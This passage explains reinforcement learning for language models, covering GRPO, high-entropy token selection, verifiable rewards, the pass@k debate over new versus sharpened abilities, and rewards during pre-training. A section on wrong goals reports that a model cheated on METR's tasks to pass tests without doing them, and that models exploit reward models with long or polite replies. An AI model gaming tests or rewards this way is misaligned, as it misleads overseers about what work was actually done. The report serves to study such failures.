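Ordinary next-token training on the correct answer would give it a weight of 1 and ignore the other three. That answer would also usually come from text the model didn't write. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, which removes the mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates.

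In practice, developers make several updates with each batch of answers. GRPO therefore also tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio has moved too far in the direction set by the reward, that token stops contributing to the update.

### Equal weighting within an answer

In GRPO, every token of an answer has the same advantage. The second answer in the table correctly works out that the patient needs three tablets a day, but training lowers the probability of that step's tokens with the same weight as those of the wrong multiplication. Over many samples this partly corrects itself, because the correct step also appears in correct answers and the wrong multiplication does not. But the problem of equal token weighting described in the GPT-3 paper remains, because the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones without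 identifying which tokens in an answer were decisive.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether most of these tokens are needed. They first had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of solutions to competition problems, and measured the entropy of its prediction at each token. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what to write. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a coin toss. These were often words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", while the lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts of formulas.

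They then trained each of three base models twice on mathematics problems with a method derived from GRPO, once using all tokens and once using only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Score, all tokens | Score, top 20% only | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |
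| Qwen3, 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |

Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Most of the learning therefore came from a minority of tokens, and dropping the rest did no harm.

It is less certain that dropping the unselected tokens helps. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing and did slightly worse on one of the six tests. About three quarters of the largest model's gain came from two sets of problems from the American AIME competition, which have only 30 problems each. Answers also got longer at every size, so part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, although the smallest model's answers grew by 37% with almost no gain. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, training on only the selected tokens again did better, but they found this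 result less convincing because both versions scored so low.

High entropy may be a better guide to which tokens matter during reinforcement learning than during pre-training, where random serial numbers also have high entropy. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses the uncertain token itself, and the reward provides some evidence of whether the choice was good.

Token selection can also work in fine-tuning. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a strong model only at the points where its predictions differed most from a weak model's. On average across seven mathematics tests, this did better than ordinary fine-tuning for three of five models, equally well for one and slightly worse for one. For one of the models, it used about 20,000 tokens instead of 1.8 million. But the method also changed the training target from the actual next token to one based on the difference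 between the two models, so the results may not be due to token selection alone.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

The first widely used rewards came from people. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank several outputs for the same request. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores as rewards. People preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, which is still among the clearest evidence that a better objective can help more than scale. However, the comparison concerns following instructions, and InstructGPT had also trained on written demonstrations.

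In mathematics and programming, a program can often score a model's answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with making the method famous. DeepSeek also showed that it can work on a base model without first fine-tuning the model on examples.

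The improvements can be large. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used GRPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 77.5% on MATH-500 and from 28.5% to 39.6% on a harder set of olympiad problems.

Some of the improvement in such gains has little to do with mathematics. The checking program looks for the final answer in a box, and a base model may put it elsewhere or write several boxes. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test. They concluded that short reinforcement learning runs partly teach a model to follow instructions and present its answer properly.

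### New abilities or more reliable ones?

How much the limits of prediction matter depends on whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the model will still lack whatever pre-training failed to teach.

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts. A measure called pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

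1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1%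 to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions.

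They did find one method, distillation, that raised success at every number of attempts. Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1, usually with the ordinary next-token loss. In this comparison, prediction on better text added more ability than reinforcement learning did. However, the better text came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to prediction alone.

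*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after training, more problems went from having at least one correct solution to having none than the reverse. Training may still have produced some real gains, which a fall in the total number of solved problems can hide.

### Can longer training change the result?

The best-known reply, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), claimed that sufficiently long reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. A separate Nvidia report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes one such run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 processor-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions.

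Long training runs usually stall because the model starts giving only a few kinds of answer. Nvidia's researchers sampled at a high temperature to keep the answers varied, and added a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Whenever progress stopped, they replaced that earlier version with a recent one. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Long training can therefore keep improving a model, but we can't tell from single-attempt accuracy whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it already had.

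Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder test for this purpose, *MATH-Beyond*. It contains 181 problems at the level of high-school competitions, each of which at least one of a range of small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Stronger models such as GPT-5-Mini could solve them. Nvidia's model and two others trained with reinforcement learning did poorly. Newer Qwen3 models did better, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to training data more like the test. Even if long training adds some abilities, it evidently did not add the ones these problems need.

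Yang (2026) found in *What Outcome RL Buys* that much of a model's gain from training can come from finishing on time, which is another reason for caution. Tests limit the number of tokens a model can use, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing more often, being right more often on finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

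When the token limit was tight, most of the gain from training came from finishing answers within the limit. On problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% at that limit and their starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems. A later version of ProRL was tested on physics at the token limit used in its training, and its whole gain came from finishing answers within that limit.

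When the starting model already had enough tokens, training mostly made it right more often. On physics, this happened in all 16 such cases. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved. This gain was small even though the definition of a new ability was generous, since eight failures by the starting model are weak evidence that it can't solve a problem. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and found that just 3.5% held up when he sampled more answers or read the solutions. All 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

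### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

The formula for the weights explains part of this. If all four answers to the tablet question are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and all the weights are 0 too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained with GRPO therefore learns nothing from a problem unless at least one sampled answer is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time.

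Cai and colleagues got around this by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, so this is evidence for combining the two methods, not for reinforcement learning alone.

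Chen and colleagues found signs that training on rewards alone can help a model solve new problems. During their training run, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. If a model already solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise this chance, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lose solutions to other problems.

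They then gave most of the weight to problems the model rarely or never solved. When all eight answers to a problem were wrong, their method made all of them less likely instead of ignoring the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
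| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| More weight on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

Reweighting problems thus removed the loss at 256 attempts but slightly lowered accuracy on a single attempt. The gain on AIME 2025 was three more problems out of 30, and on two other tests the reweighted model did about as well as the base model at 256 attempts. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model that succeeds on 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

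### A blurred distinction

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that a model can solve new problems by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 12% of the time. The model could already do each step, but before this training it would not have found the full solution in a realistic number of attempts.

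Some results don't clearly support either side. Bangera and Gupta followed a model with about 1 billion parameters through reinforcement learning on school word problems. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still conclude that training only brought out existing knowledge, partly because probes of the model's internal activity got no better at detecting mistakes in reasoning. The results support this for most of the problems, which the base model could already solve, but not for the few solved only after training.

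*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. A feature can become more useful without the model being able to solve anything new, so this is at most suggestive evidence of new abilities.

The evidence suggests that training towards a goal mainly makes small open models more reliable. This is still valuable, because a pharmacist who has to check every answer can't use a model that works out the right dose once in 256 attempts, but might be able to use one that gets it right 99 times in 100. It is unclear how far these results apply to the leading companies' models, which are much larger and probably get far more reinforcement learning.

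### How much a single reward can teach

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a language model because each reward carries so little information. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. Next-token training instead corrects the model at every token. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, 10,000 tokens of text contain about 28,000 bits that the model failed to predict. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-token training from the same amount of computation.

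Counting all bits equally makes the comparison too favourable to prediction. Most of the 28,000 bits are about wording, whereas the one bit from the reward is about whether the answer was right, which the user cares about. This is the same as the earlier objection to weighting all tokens equally.

Ord's evidence on how much computation these gains require comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%, and using 100 times as much for each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Combining this with others' estimates, Ord guesses that matching the gain from one full generation of GPT would take a million times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

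Once reinforcement learning takes as much computation as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning means the whole training run takes 5.5 times as much computation. These figures are rough. Ord read them off charts with unlabelled axes for one company and one kind of problem, and they hold only if the methods do not become more efficient.

### Rewards during pre-training

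Some researchers have tried to bring rewards into pre-training itself, where text is plentiful. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason before predicting the next token, and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. *RLP* (2025) rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

reward = ln p(next token | text and reasoning) − ln p(next token | text)

If reasoning about the clues in a detective novel raises the probability of the murderer's name from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is the increase in log probability, 1.79 nats. Reasoning about a comma that the model already predicts with near certainty earns almost no reward. The reward therefore concentrates on tokens that reasoning helps to predict, and nobody has to label them. Reasoning doesn't help with an arbitrary fact such as a drug's dose, because a model that never learned the number can't deduce it. The method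 still rewards prediction, so it treats equally deducible tokens alike, whether or not they matter to users. Writing out reasoning for each prediction also takes far more computation than an ordinary training step.

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does address arbitrary facts. It argues that a model confuses rare facts with common ones. If the training text mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times more often than another brand's blue shoes, the model may learn that shoes are red regardless of brand. The paper's remedy is to find the false answers to which the model gives the highest probability and train it to prefer the true one.

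Despite the name, the method is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and it continues the training of finished base models. It uses direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The loss is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p(true)/p₀(true)) − ln(p(false)/p₀(false))])

where p₀ is the probability before this training, σ is the S-shaped function from the learning-time curves, and β sets the strength. Only the gap between the two answers matters. Suppose the true answer starts at 0.01 and the false one at 0.40. Lowering the false answer to 0.04 reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the true one to 0.10, although it leaves the model no more likely to state the truth. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement.

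The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things.

| Base model | Before | Preference loss only | Next-token loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |

The preference loss made results worse on its own but helped when combined with prediction. In the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from further next-token training on the facts, but the same training made Llama worse. The method also needs a list of facts, so like salient span masking and Rho-1, it depends on someone choosing what the model should know.

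### When the reward names the wrong goal

Goal-directed training fixes the objective only if the reward measures what the developer wants. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

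If the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, the cheating would count as success. The figures show that a model can pass tests without doing the task, but they come from an evaluation and don't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating.

Reward models have a similar weakness. *Scaling Up RL* gives the example of a model that learns to write superficially polite or needlessly long replies because they score well. Length also helped the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. This is worse than the same error in a fixed training text because the model keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces those that exploit the scoring.

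Even a check against a known answer can go wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways common checking programs misjudge mathematical answers. If a model writes 20 and then corrects itself to 25, some programs read only the first number, which would penalize the model for correcting its mistake. A check of the final answer also rewards a correct result from faulty reasoning. This matters more for a drug calculation than for a quiz, because the same faulty method may give the next patient a wrong dose.

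Some goals come from the conditions of training. If an answer cut off by a token limit gets no reward, however good its reasoning, a model trained under a tight limit learns to be brief. Brevity can be useful, but a developer who looks only at the score may mistake it for improvement at physics.

Next-token prediction also has the wrong goal, since nobody ultimately wants a model that reproduces web pages. But its goal is stable, and a model can't raise its score by making the text easier to predict. Reinforcement learning can target what people want much more directly, but it also makes the model more likely to exploit any mistake in how they specify it.

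### Why these methods need a predictive base model

Reinforcement learning can build great skill from scratch in some settings. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Most games have a winner, so even a very poor player gets useful rewards.

Reinforcement learning could not, in practice, start from a language model with random parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a model would write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Even if millions of different answers were acceptable, it would in effect never receive its first reward. Pre-training makes correct answers likely enough to sample. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives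 good answers a reasonable probability.

Wang and colleagues came near this limit with the base model of Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of the training problems and soon began repeating words. Reinforcement learning became workable only after they fine-tuned the Llama model on 10,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

Even when training succeeds, much of the base model's behaviour remains. After Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions where it was most uncertain were the same as before, but it had learned to choose better there.
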